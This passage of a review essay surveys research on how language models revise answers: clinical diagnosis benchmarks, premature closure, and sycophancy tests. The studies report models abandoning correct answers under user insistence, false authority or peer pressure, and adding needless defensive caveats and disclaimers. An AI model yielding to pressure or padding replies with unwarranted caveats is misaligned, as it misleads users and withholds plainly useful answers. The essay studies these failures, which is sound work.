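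These results come from small open models, and Qwen3-8B ran without visible reasoning. It could barely do the task. Given one patient who would soon need a ventilator and one who would not, it rated the first as higher risk about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its Brier score of about 0.28 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50 percent. A model that gets so little from the measurements may rely on an earlier number because it has nothing better to use. It is not known whether the leading models of late 2026 would do the same, and GPT-5-mini's results in MINT are a reason to doubt it.

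### How far one new fact should move a diagnosis

Medical schools have long used script concordance tests to assess how trainees respond to a single new fact. In a made-up example, a physician suspects that a patient with chest pain has a blood clot in the lung, then learns that one calf is swollen. The trainee rates how this changes the likelihood of a clot in the lung, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change.

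The test is scored against the answers of a panel of experts who rate the same items. Under the usual scoring method, an answer earns full credit if it was the panel's most common choice and partial credit if fewer experts chose it. If six of ten experts answer +1, three answer +2 and one answers 0, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* introduced a benchmark of 750 such items from ten medical datasets and compared models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. GPT-4o scored 63.6 percent, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models matched or beat students on several exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians.

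McCoy and colleagues published a larger version in 2025 with ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8 percent, and two other reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.5 and 52.1 percent. That summary suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with o3's top score.

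The models' most consistent fault was over-updating. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that they chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. They had particular trouble with irrelevant facts, which, according to ICT&health's *Study* (2025), they tried to justify instead of dismissing. The physicians in Kostopoulou's study also treated neutral findings as meaningful, but as support for a diagnosis they already held. A model in a script concordance test has not given a diagnosis of its own, so it can make this mistake even with no earlier diagnosis to defend.

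The panel may be too cautious. If physicians under-update as Edwards's volunteers did with the poker chips, a model that updated correctly would seem extreme by comparison. That could explain some of the models' extra −2 and +2 ratings, but not their failure to give a 0 to facts that experienced clinicians consider irrelevant. All the models named here date from 2024 and 2025.

### One vivid detail

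In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar studied a similar error in newer models. They wrote short cases in which a common illness was the intended answer, then added one detail that suggested a rarer disease, such as a trip, a job or a relative's illness. The four answer options, which included the rarer disease as a lure, stayed the same. They compared 22 models with 47 clinicians and medical students on 21 cases.

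| Who answered | Chose the lure without the detail | Chose the lure with the detail | Intended answer with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and students | 2.0% | 27.8% | 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1% | 59.4% | 39.0% |

Every model chose the lure more often than the human participants did overall. Residents chose it in 16 percent of cases, attending physicians in 29 percent, and students in 42 percent, though these groups were small.

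This is severe over-updating if the answer key is right, but the key is arguable, as one of the cases shows. A 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and muscle aches for five days, and the added detail is that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago. The intended answer is an ordinary respiratory infection, and the lure is malaria. But malaria is common in Nigeria, and physicians learn to rule it out urgently in anyone who develops a fever after such a trip. The detail should make malaria much more probable, but the case doesn't give the figures needed to tell whether malaria becomes more likely than a respiratory infection.

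Nadkarni and Omar reviewed the cases with physicians and removed those in which the detail made the lure the most likely answer. They also point out that participants chose the intended answer 86 percent of the time. But that figure comes from the cases without the detail, so it can't show that the intended answers are right for the cases that include it. In those cases, agreement with the intended answer fell to 55 percent.

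The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models chose the lure, as one would expect if the prompt left unclear whether to name the most likely disease or the one a physician must not miss. Across all 100 cases, the three strongest models chose the lure 51 percent of the time when the detail was present. Telling them to prioritize common causes and the whole presentation cut this to 26 percent, while telling them to avoid missing rare or serious diseases raised it to 74 percent. The first instruction also raised their accuracy on these cases from 45 to 69 percent, so the models evidently had enough knowledge to choose the common illness more often than they did without it.

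Nadkarni and Omar turned reasoning off so that all the models would answer under the same conditions. Physicians had time to think, and people who ask the strongest models medical questions usually have reasoning on. The 59 percent therefore describes how those models answer without reasoning. Each case also came in a single message, so the experiment measures how much weight a model gives to a detail, not whether it would drop the lure after a negative malaria test.

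### Answering too soon is a different failure

Some researchers call answering without enough information "premature closure". Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from medical exam questions and allowed models to decline to answer. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, still chose a wrong option about 70 percent of the time on average. A prompt that encouraged them to abstain when unsure lowered this to 48 percent.

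They also tested answers to open-ended health questions. When a question lacked necessary details but contained no sign of danger, the models gave specific guidance 73 to 96 percent of the time. When a question lacked necessary details but also contained signs of an emergency, they did so only 5 to 36 percent of the time. The models seem better at recognizing danger than at recognizing that they don't know enough.

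Handler and colleagues scored a single response in each case, so their results don't show whether a model would change its answer later. Answering too soon and failing to correct a mistake can occur separately. In MINT, GPT-5-mini and MedGemma-1.5-4B both answered too soon, but only GPT-5-mini corrected itself.

The same limit applies to Safe-Psych, the benchmark in *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026), because each trial ends as soon as the model gives a diagnosis, so the benchmark cannot show whether later evidence would have changed that diagnosis. Safe-Psych was built from 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. The model receives each note in up to five sections, starting with the symptoms, and psychiatrists marked the earliest point at which a diagnosis was justified. With a neutral prompt, most of the models' diagnoses came before that point, and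 these were less accurate than diagnoses made on time. GPT-5.4 asked for more information after the first section in only about a quarter of the cases that called for it. Instructions to ask or abstain when unsure reduced early diagnoses, but the models then gave no diagnosis for many patients whose notes justified one.

An early diagnosis can be useful if the model treats it as provisional. According to epocrates' summary of a 2026 *Science* study by Brodeur and colleagues, a model named the correct diagnosis or something close to it at triage in 67 percent of 76 emergency cases, compared with 50 to 55 percent for attending physicians. But models may not consider good alternatives, which would leave them more to do when evidence for one arrives. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Rao and colleagues found models to be accurate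 at final diagnoses but much weaker at listing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms.

### When the model has to order the tests

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which facts the model saw. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, instead had models ask for the facts. They wrote 20 difficult blood cancer cases from scratch, so that the cases could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each case has three rounds, from the first visit to the full laboratory workup. In each round, the model requests one item at a time before it commits to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

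The 32 models requested about 57 percent of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the last, which contained the genetic and molecular results that determine treatment. Models that requested more also scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69, although better models may just do both. Failing to request information is an earlier failure than those in MINT, because a model that doesn't order the decisive test has no result to update on. Its final diagnosis may be a reasonable reading of the facts it has.

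By the last round, the models had fully corrected 34 percent of the 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right. Two of the best models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, corrected six of six and seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. The numbers for each model are small, but the differences are large enough to suggest that newer, stronger models can revise a faulty first diagnosis.

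Braitsch and colleagues also report that 51 percent of the diagnoses that were right in the first round were no longer fully right in the last. They say the models anchored on their initial level of detail, not on the wrong disease. The standard for a right answer also rose each round, and the last round required the exact molecular subtype. In one case, 26 of the 29 models that began with a correct diagnosis ended without full credit. Models had diagnosed myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, in the first round, then changed to acute myeloid leukemia when the evidence called for it. They lost credit because they did not give the leukemia's complete classification, so the benchmark recorded a sound change of diagnosis as a decline.

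## Telling evidence from pressure

In the medical experiments, models usually revised a diagnosis because new facts had arrived. In ordinary conversation, users also disagree without offering new facts. Suppose the assistant in the backup example has read the log line and correctly blamed the full disk, and the user replies, "No, I'm sure it's the password." An assistant that changes its answer whenever someone contradicts it will go back to blaming the password. The same habit would have made it seem to respond well to evidence one message earlier, when the user contradicted the password theory with a log line.

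A test of how well a model updates has to measure both how often it corrects a wrong answer when given good evidence and how often it gives up a right answer when a user merely insists. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both rates in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After the model's first answer, the user either suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure, or supplied a reference note such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 61 percent of its wrong answers after reading the note, and Qwen3 8B corrected 54 percent. But Llama gave up 71 percent of its right answers under pressure, compared with 17 percent for Qwen3. A test that used only the notes would not have shown most of the difference between the two models.

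Some researchers count a change of answer as sycophancy whether the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls the first kind "regressive" and the second "progressive". Calling both sycophancy makes sense for the paper's test, in which the user backs either answer with invented citations, so a model that ends up right has still relied on fabricated support.

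### What "Are you sure?" does

A challenge without reasons can still improve a model's answers by prompting the model to reconsider them. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested four small open models by asking them multiple-choice questions and then replying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3 4B had only 96 tokens to respond, it corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers and gave up 8 percent of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 percent and gave up 14 percent.

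Whether the challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Here a is the share of first answers that were right, c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers it gives up. With the longer reply, Qwen3 4B had an a of 0.66, so its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or 5.7 points. The two terms cancel when a equals c / (c + k), which is 76 percent here. Challenging a model with the same c and k but a higher initial accuracy than 76 percent would make it less accurate.

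The models in this experiment had to give their first answer immediately, so the challenge was their first chance to reason about the question. A model that had already reasoned would probably gain less from reconsidering.

### Suggesting one alternative at a time

Users also propose other explanations without insisting on them. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how 17 models handle this, using three sets of medical questions. In its "stick or switch" method, the model first chooses between two options. In each later turn, it sees one more option and must either stick to its choice or switch.

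The method tests three abilities separately. In one version, the first set of options includes the correct diagnosis, and the model has to defend it against wrong alternatives. In another, the researchers remove the correct diagnosis, so the model should choose "none of the above" and keep refusing the alternatives. The third also starts with a correct refusal, but then offers either the correct diagnosis, which the model should adopt, or another wrong one. The table shows results on difficult published cases from the *JAMA* family of medical journals.

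| Model | Kept the correct diagnosis throughout | Kept refusing throughout | Left a refusal for a wrong diagnosis | Left a refusal for the correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 49% | 20% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 19% | 53% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60% | 19% | 47% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% | 26% | 60% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 13% | 47% | 47% |

GPT-4o did as well as GPT-5.2 at adopting correct diagnoses, but it also accepted more than half of the wrong ones. GPT-5.2 was far more selective, though it abandoned half of its justified refusals by the end.

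Guo and colleagues say a model is "blind switching" when it adopts right and wrong suggestions at about the same rate. On average, the models they tested adopted correct suggestions 23 to 29 percentage points more often than wrong ones, depending on the set of questions, so their claim that most models tend toward blind switching overstates their results. The clearest cases of blind switching were Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, and two models with a billion parameters came close.

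The three Qwen3 models may have been choosing almost at random, perhaps because they had to answer without reasoning. On the two question sets with four options, they kept their original choice through all three turns 12 to 14 percent of the time, whether it was a correct diagnosis or a refusal. Flipping a coin at each turn would give 12.5 percent. The results don't look like sycophancy, which Guo and colleagues suggest as a cause, because a sycophantic model would accept most suggestions and these accepted about half.

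Accuracy also fell when the options arrived one at a time. For the *JAMA* cases, it averaged 53 percent when models saw all the options together and 39 percent when they had to choose correctly at every turn. Some of this loss comes from the test's rules, which end the sequence after one wrong switch, so the model can't change back. Guo and colleagues report even larger losses for refusals, but their baseline figures for refusals are identical to those for accuracy, so the size of those losses is doubtful.

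### Following a group

Systems that combine several models often show each one the others' answers, which puts a model under pressure from a majority. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 questions, then saw six simulated peers' answers, without reasons, and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

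Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models gave up 62.9 percent of their right answers, up from 15.6 percent. Models corrected 51.5 percent of their wrong answers when all six peers agreed on the right one, a smaller rise from 32.7 percent.

The design of the comparison favors that conclusion, because the right answer already led the vote in the baseline. Moving to six right peers adds three votes to the leader, while moving to six wrong peers removes all three and gives six to a rival answer. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first got wrong are also likely to be harder. The models differ greatly, too. Qwen2.5 7B followed a unanimous group more than 95 percent of the time whether the group was right or wrong, while Gemma 2 9B gave up 18 percent of its right answers and corrected only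 5 percent of its wrong ones.

When the group was unanimously wrong, asking the models to think step by step cut harmful changes from 64 to 37 percent, but it also made helpful changes less common. Asking them to reflect before finalizing their answer also cut harmful changes, to 41 percent, and it lowered helpful changes from 53 to 33 percent when the group was unanimously right. Lee found that giving models room to reason mainly increased corrections. One likely reason for the difference is that Qu's models had also reasoned before their first answer, and that reasoning was still in the transcript when they saw the peers' answers.

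### Doctors who insist and patients who are sure

Medical tests add realistic pressures, such as appeals to seniority and fear of harm. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 800 medical questions and pressed them for three turns after a correct answer. By the third turn, GPT-4o had abandoned 16 percent of its correct answers when the user only asked it to check again. That rose to 58 percent when the user suggested that a wrong answer was safer, 63 percent when the user made a plausible but false physiological argument, and 96 percent when the user posed as the chief of medicine. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 98 percent across all four kinds of pressure. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 kept most of their correct answers, so accurate models can withstand such pressure.

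Patients can also influence a model by how they describe their symptoms. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested this with a simulated patient who believed in a wrong diagnosis, stressed the symptoms that fitted it and played down the rest. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82 percent with a neutral patient to 74 percent with a biased one, and GPT-3.5's fell from 64 to 25 percent, no better than guessing. Some loss is reasonable, because a slanted account is worse evidence. Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of every model's errors matched the patient's belief, but a third would match by chance because there were three wrong options.

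Passing the finished transcript to o1-mini, an early reasoning model, raised accuracy by 10 to 39 points for most of the models. This could be because o1-mini had not taken part in the conversation, or because it was better at diagnosis than most of the models it replaced.

These tests show how models respond to bad input. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) also measured how models respond to good input, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 settings of eight models. A simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen the right one.

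| Model | Accepted the argument for the right diagnosis | Accepted the argument for a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | 26% | 6% |

GPT-5 with more reasoning was the hardest of these to mislead and also the hardest to correct. Without reasoning, its odds of accepting the right argument were about 7.5 times its odds of accepting the wrong one, compared with about 5.4 times with more reasoning. On this measure, reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to change its answer but no better at telling the right argument from the wrong one. The comparison is imperfect because reasoning probably left it with harder mistakes to correct. The clinician also offered arguments, not new test results.

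The quality of an argument mattered. In 20 of the 21 settings, models accepted a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than one that the case contradicted. Giving reasons had a less consistent effect. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted a wrong diagnosis 46 percent of the time when the clinician gave reasons for it and 17 percent when the clinician just asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, accepting a wrong diagnosis 43 percent of the time with reasons and 74 percent without.

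### When an opinion is evidence

Most of these tests fail a model for giving up a right answer without being shown new facts. But a user's disagreement, like the hunch about the full disk, is weak evidence, so a rational model should become a little less confident and still keep any answer it was sure of. In Lee's experiment, Qwen3 4B abandoned 11 percent of the right answers it had given with at least 90 percent confidence.

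Agreement within a group can be much stronger evidence. On a four-option question, suppose each peer is right 60 percent of the time and errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. Each vote then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, and six independent votes for the same answer have a combined ratio of about 8,300. A model using these assumptions would be right to follow Qu's unanimous peers, even though the researchers had made them wrong. If all six peers had copied one source, the ratio would be only 4.5. For the same reason, a chief of medicine who repeats an opinion three times gives the model little more evidence than one who states it once.

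A model therefore needs to weigh opinions rather than ignore them. In one of the prompts they tested, Shapira and colleagues told the model to treat a user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree".

Atwell and colleagues designed BASIL to separate the rational part of a shift from the sycophantic part. They give a model some evidence and ask for the probability of an outcome, such as a particular ending to a partly finished negotiation. They ask again after adding that a named third party believes the outcome will occur, and a third time with the user holding that belief instead. A third party's opinion carries information but gives the model less reason to please anyone, so any further shift when the user holds it is a sign of sycophancy. The table gives both shifts in log-odds, averaged over tasks that also included moral judgments and cultural norms.

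| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

If these are natural logarithms, a shift of 0.32 multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and a shift of 1.16 by about 3.2. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion was someone else's. A simple before-and-after test would miss this and make the model look fairly sycophantic. The two small Llama models shifted only when the opinion was the user's.

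The third party is an imperfect control. A user may know more about the situation than a stranger does, which would justify some of the further shift. Mentioning a stranger's opinion may also hint at the user's own view, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, which would make the further shift too small.

They also measured whether a user's opinion moved models away from Bayes' rule, as applied to each model's own prior and likelihoods. The opinion increased the error of models that had over-updated on the evidence and usually reduced the error of those that had under-updated. This follows almost automatically, because the opinion always favored the outcome that the evidence was meant to support. The Bayesian calculation also gives the opinion no weight, although the framework elsewhere treats it as evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5's error was typically about 27 percentage points with or without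 the opinion, so its handling of evidence was a much bigger problem than its deference to the user.

### Drift without decisive evidence

Models can also change their views gradually over a long conversation that contains no decisive evidence. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after a long task. After ten rounds of debate with another model on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 25 percent. When the other model's only aim was to persuade, GPT-5 changed its position in 73 percent of cases.

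Reading had smaller effects. Grok 4 changed its position on 27 percent of political questions after reading long texts by political and historical figures, and GPT-5 did so on 13.5 percent. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of its positions after doing its own web research, so repeating the questions can't explain much of the effect of reading.

The models' tool choices also changed, though not always at the same rate as their stated positions. Claude Sonnet 4's tool choices changed in 40 percent of the debate cases, compared with 25 percent for its stated positions. With persuasion, stated positions mostly changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

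No one can say how far the models should have moved, because these questions have no agreed answers and some of the arguments may have been good. But a reader who knows that a text presents one side should expect it to contain arguments for that side, and should discount them. Troubleshooting can go wrong in the same way if a user keeps returning to the password theory for twenty messages that add text about passwords but no new evidence.

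### Does training against sycophancy make models stubborn?

No study settles whether the leading models of late 2026 can tell evidence from pressure. Training small models against sycophancy sometimes makes them resist good evidence.

Ma and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained their four models to keep right answers under pressure, then checked whether the models still used the reference notes. The training didn't reduce yielding in Qwen3 8B, which rarely gave way to begin with. It did in the other three models on all four sets of questions, but in 9 of those 12 cases the model became worse at using at least one form of the evidence. Some of the losses were only one to three points. The largest was on a fact-checking task, where Llama 3.1 8B gave way 33 points less often but also corrected its wrong answers about 50 points less often. On questions about obscure facts, the same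 model improved at both.

Training on both skills together reduced the conflict, but it remained in 7 of 16 cases. Ma and colleagues suggest that the two behaviors rely on some of the same mechanisms, because the neurons that contributed most to each overlapped heavily. Part of that overlap could come from the method, which compared each kind of follow-up message with no follow-up. Any follow-up from a user might activate some of the same neurons.

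Other training results are harder to interpret. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27 to 47 percent of correct suggestions. But the user gave no reasons for the suggestions and added "I am not sure", so rejecting some suggestions was defensible. The paper's own method, which trains models to reason adaptively, raised acceptance to 65 percent for a Mistral model and 80 percent for a Qwen model.

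Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of holding firm, which cut the share of right answers it gave up from 98 percent to 0.2 percent. In a separate test with valid corrective evidence, their method led to corrections in 60 percent of cases, compared with 98 and 78 percent for two rival training methods that were much worse at resisting pressure. They give no figure for the untrained model, so it isn't clear that their training made it less likely to accept corrections. Their combined score of 90 percent mostly reflects firmness, because the trained Llama started out right on 77 percent of the questions, and a model with that record would score 77 percent by never changing an answer.

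Atwell and colleagues rewarded consistency with Bayes' rule instead of resistance to users, though they tested this only on Llama 3.2 1B. One version, BayesDPO, trained the model on pairs of probabilities to prefer the one closer to what its own prior and likelihoods implied. This reduced the total shift caused by a user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.70 in log-odds and brought the model's response to ordinary evidence closer to Bayes' rule. Fine-tuning on the model's most consistent answers also reduced the shift, but when the researchers averaged five answers to each question, the shift grew from 0.51 to 0.77. The fine-tuned model also shifted in response to a third party's opinion, which had not affected it before.

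## Caveats that remain after a hypothesis is refuted

A model can resist pressure, accept the log line, name the full disk as the cause, and still end its reply by suggesting that the user check the password. Little direct evidence exists on how often this happens, because most experiments on diagnosis and pressure score only the answer a model chooses. Researchers have come closer to measuring this with guessing games, where they can work out which hypotheses the answers so far have ruled out.

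### Hypotheses that come back in 20 Questions

Patania, Masiero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as an active Bayesian filter*, studied games of 20 Questions generated with GPT-3 and GPT-4o. After each answer, they asked a model several times whether each candidate still fitted the whole dialogue, and used the share of yes answers as the candidate's probability. Once the answerer has said that the item is a mammal, for example, the probability of a flamingo should drop to zero and stay there. In about 80 percent of the GPT-3 dialogues, candidates that had dropped to zero later regained probability, which the researchers call "resurrection". The effect was weaker in the GPT-4o dialogues.

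Some of these returns may be sampling noise. If a model accepts the flamingo 10 percent of the time, there is a 59 percent chance that five samples will all reject it and a 41 percent chance that at least one of the next five will accept it. If both happen, the flamingo will seem to return even though the model never fully dropped it. A candidate that the model wrongly rejected and then rightly restored would also count as a return. GPT-4o sometimes rejected every candidate, including the right one.

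Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, found a similar fault when they asked GPT-4o to propose candidates itself. It regularly proposed candidates that earlier answers had excluded, and did so more often as the game went on. They therefore had the model check each candidate against every earlier answer and discard any that failed. This helps only if a model, when asked directly, can recognize that a hypothesis it just proposed has already been ruled out. The full method's win rate was on average 37 percentage points higher than that of simple prompting, but the method also chose better questions, so the filter accounts for only part of the gain.

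Filbry and colleagues found that more recent reasoning models could do the updating themselves and win about as often as with Choudhury's controls. But the divergence that Filbry and colleagues use to score beliefs only lightly penalizes a model for leaving some probability on a refuted hypothesis. A model that leaves 5 percent on a hypothesis that should be at zero scores about 0.05, where zero is perfect, while one that gives zero to a hypothesis that should be at 5 percent scores about 0.49. They chose this measure because they consider it worse for a scientist to discard a hypothesis that could still be true than to be slow in dropping a refuted one.

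These studies score lists of candidates and probabilities, not the wording of a reply to a user. Some benchmarks examine free text, but they don't measure leftover caveats either. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), which tests the diagnosis of skin diseases, extracts every disease a model mentions, removes words such as "possible" and "likely", and keeps diseases that the model lists under "rule out". This is a reasonable way to check whether a model considered the right diseases, but it erases the difference between a leading diagnosis and one mentioned in passing. *MedConsultBench* (2026) comes closer, because it has a model judge whether a clinical assistant uses negative findings to exclude diagnoses or make them less likely.

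Troubleshooting examples can also be ambiguous. In *JFTA-Bench* (2026), an assistant diagnosing an industrial fault asks whether someone has misused a workstation. The user replies only that some steps on the interface seemed unfamiliar and awkward, and the assistant asks again. The benchmark classifies this as a failure to use the conversation, but the reply was vague enough that asking again was arguably right.

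### Whether hedges track belief

A leftover caveat might mean that the model still assigns the old explanation some probability, or it might be only a phrase that doesn't reflect the model's estimate. Research on hedging, which is softening a claim with words such as "might" and "I think", gives some indirect evidence.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that left out what the question was about. The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones, so a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. If a reader picked one right and one wrong answer at random and trusted the one without a hedge, flipping a coin if both or neither had one, they would choose correctly about 57 percent of the time.

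The 75.3 percent figure overstates how assured the models sounded, because the scoring rules counted "likely" and "generally" as plain statements rather than hedges. The researchers also told the models to be concise and turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting. Even so, the result is evidence against the general claim that models are too cautious. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) cites earlier work by Ulmer and colleagues, who similarly concluded that models hedge too little because they favor sounding helpful and decisive.

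A model can hedge too little overall and still hedge too much in particular places. It could state a wrong guess without a caveat in one conversation and attach an unnecessary caveat to a well-supported diagnosis in another. Making models hedge more, or less, in every case would fix one fault and worsen the other.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several signs of confidence in 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities matched the models' accuracy best, followed by worded confidence and then stated percentages. The models' words and percentages sometimes implied less than 25 percent confidence on questions with four options, which is too cautious because guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. In a smaller test with open-ended answers, worded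 confidence did slightly better than token probabilities, but both were poor.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested how models put probabilities into words when the probabilities don't come from the model's own beliefs. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated forecasts and asked them to describe each with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but they sometimes described the less likely of two events as more likely. The problem persisted when the models were given the exact probability, so the researchers attribute it to the conversion of numbers into words.

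The experiment's score also penalizes a model for leaving phrases unused, which may be unfair. The forecasts were centered on probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, and on the UN climate panel's scale, "virtually certain" means at least 99 percent. A model that followed that scale would lose points for not using the phrase. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a model could assign the password a probability of 1 percent and describe it in words that suit 20 percent.

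### Why a refuted explanation might stay in the text

The cause best supported by experiments is that the old explanation is already in the conversation. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested 24 open models on sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, then has to give up that reading at "ran". After such a sentence, the models were more likely to treat the noun in a new sentence as an object. The effect was about three-quarters as large as after a sentence in which the noun really was an object, and it also appeared in text the models wrote. In a related test with plain statements, a value kept influencing predictions in eight of nine models after a later sentence had corrected it.

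Interpreting grammar is very different from making a diagnosis, and the models did not reason before continuing the text. But Ding's results show that an interpretation can still affect later wording after the text has ruled it out.

Removing the old explanation from the assistant's own messages may not stop it from reappearing. In *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), two models wrote articles from source material and earlier generated articles, some of which repeated a false account and treated it as unresolved. After the researchers deleted the false details from the earlier articles, the details still appeared in new ones because the source material contained them. In the backup example, the user's report of the successful login would still mention the password.

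*A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026) studied unnecessary qualifications in a more recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol. When the model expanded 25 short business drafts into reports of about 500 words, it added 59 defensive statements, more than two per report. One draft set a goal of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. Although nobody had claimed otherwise, the model added that delivering the technology would not by itself show that the project had met its objectives.

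| Instruction added to the request | Defensive statements added |
|---|---|
| None | 59 |
| Avoid over-defensive writing | 15 |
| Avoid defensive writing | 7 |
| Ignore doubts and claims that are not in the draft | 1 |

With the instruction to avoid defensive writing, the same objection sometimes remained but was phrased positively. The processing-time report now stated that the project's assessment should cover operational improvements as well as completion of the technology. A search for words such as "however" or "not" would miss this, and could also miss "For completeness, confirm that the password is current."

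In another test, Chang gave the model a list of possible objections with the probability that an ordinary reader would raise each one, and told it to ignore the improbable ones. The model still wrote an objection rated at 10 percent into the report. Chang suggests that once an objection is in the input, the model tends to use it. Chang fixed this by giving the writing model only the objections that a separate filter had selected, which left two defensive statements in the 25 reports.

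This small study used another language model as the judge, and the objection rated at 10 percent is a single case. The request for a "rigorous" report for a supervisor may also have invited qualifications. Chang reports that Liao and colleagues found that GPT models add more qualifications when a user asks them to check their claims, and more still when the user asks them to address reviewers' concerns. Asking for a careful diagnosis may therefore produce extra caveats.

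Training is another possible cause. Developers train assistants partly on ratings of their replies, often with a reward model that predicts human raters' preferences. If raters like balanced answers, a reply that covers both the disk and the password could score well. Terranova and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reward models tend to score highly confident replies higher, which seems to conflict with a preference for balance, but a reply can sound confident and still list every possible check. A test that grades only the named cause would also not penalize a model for including the extra check.

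Developers' published guidelines don't explain well why models keep these caveats, since OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to express real uncertainty and avoid needless disclaimers. A model could still learn to do the first better than the second, because a missing warning can cause obvious harm, while an extra one only slightly inconveniences each reader.

Legal liability gives companies a similar motive to prefer warnings. Sadi and colleagues asked their five models 50 safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The replies contained a caveat 91 percent of the time when the user gave no identity, 99 percent when the user claimed to be a patient with a new prescription, 94 percent for a claimed physician, and 90 percent for a claimed researcher. Claiming expertise didn't reliably reduce the caveats. But a warning is almost part of the answer to a question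 about bleach and ammonia, and the study doesn't show that liability caused the caveats. Liability also doesn't explain advice to check a working password, since that advice wouldn't protect a company from a lawsuit.

Models may also add these caveats because they imitate cautious writing in their training data. Technical support pages, for example, list every common cause because their writers can't see the reader's machine. Such a list is out of place in a reply to someone who has just reported a test result. But a general habit of caution should produce caveats about many different causes. If the assistant adds a caveat only about the cause it first proposed, the influence of its earlier text is a better explanation.

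### "Cannot be excluded" in radiology

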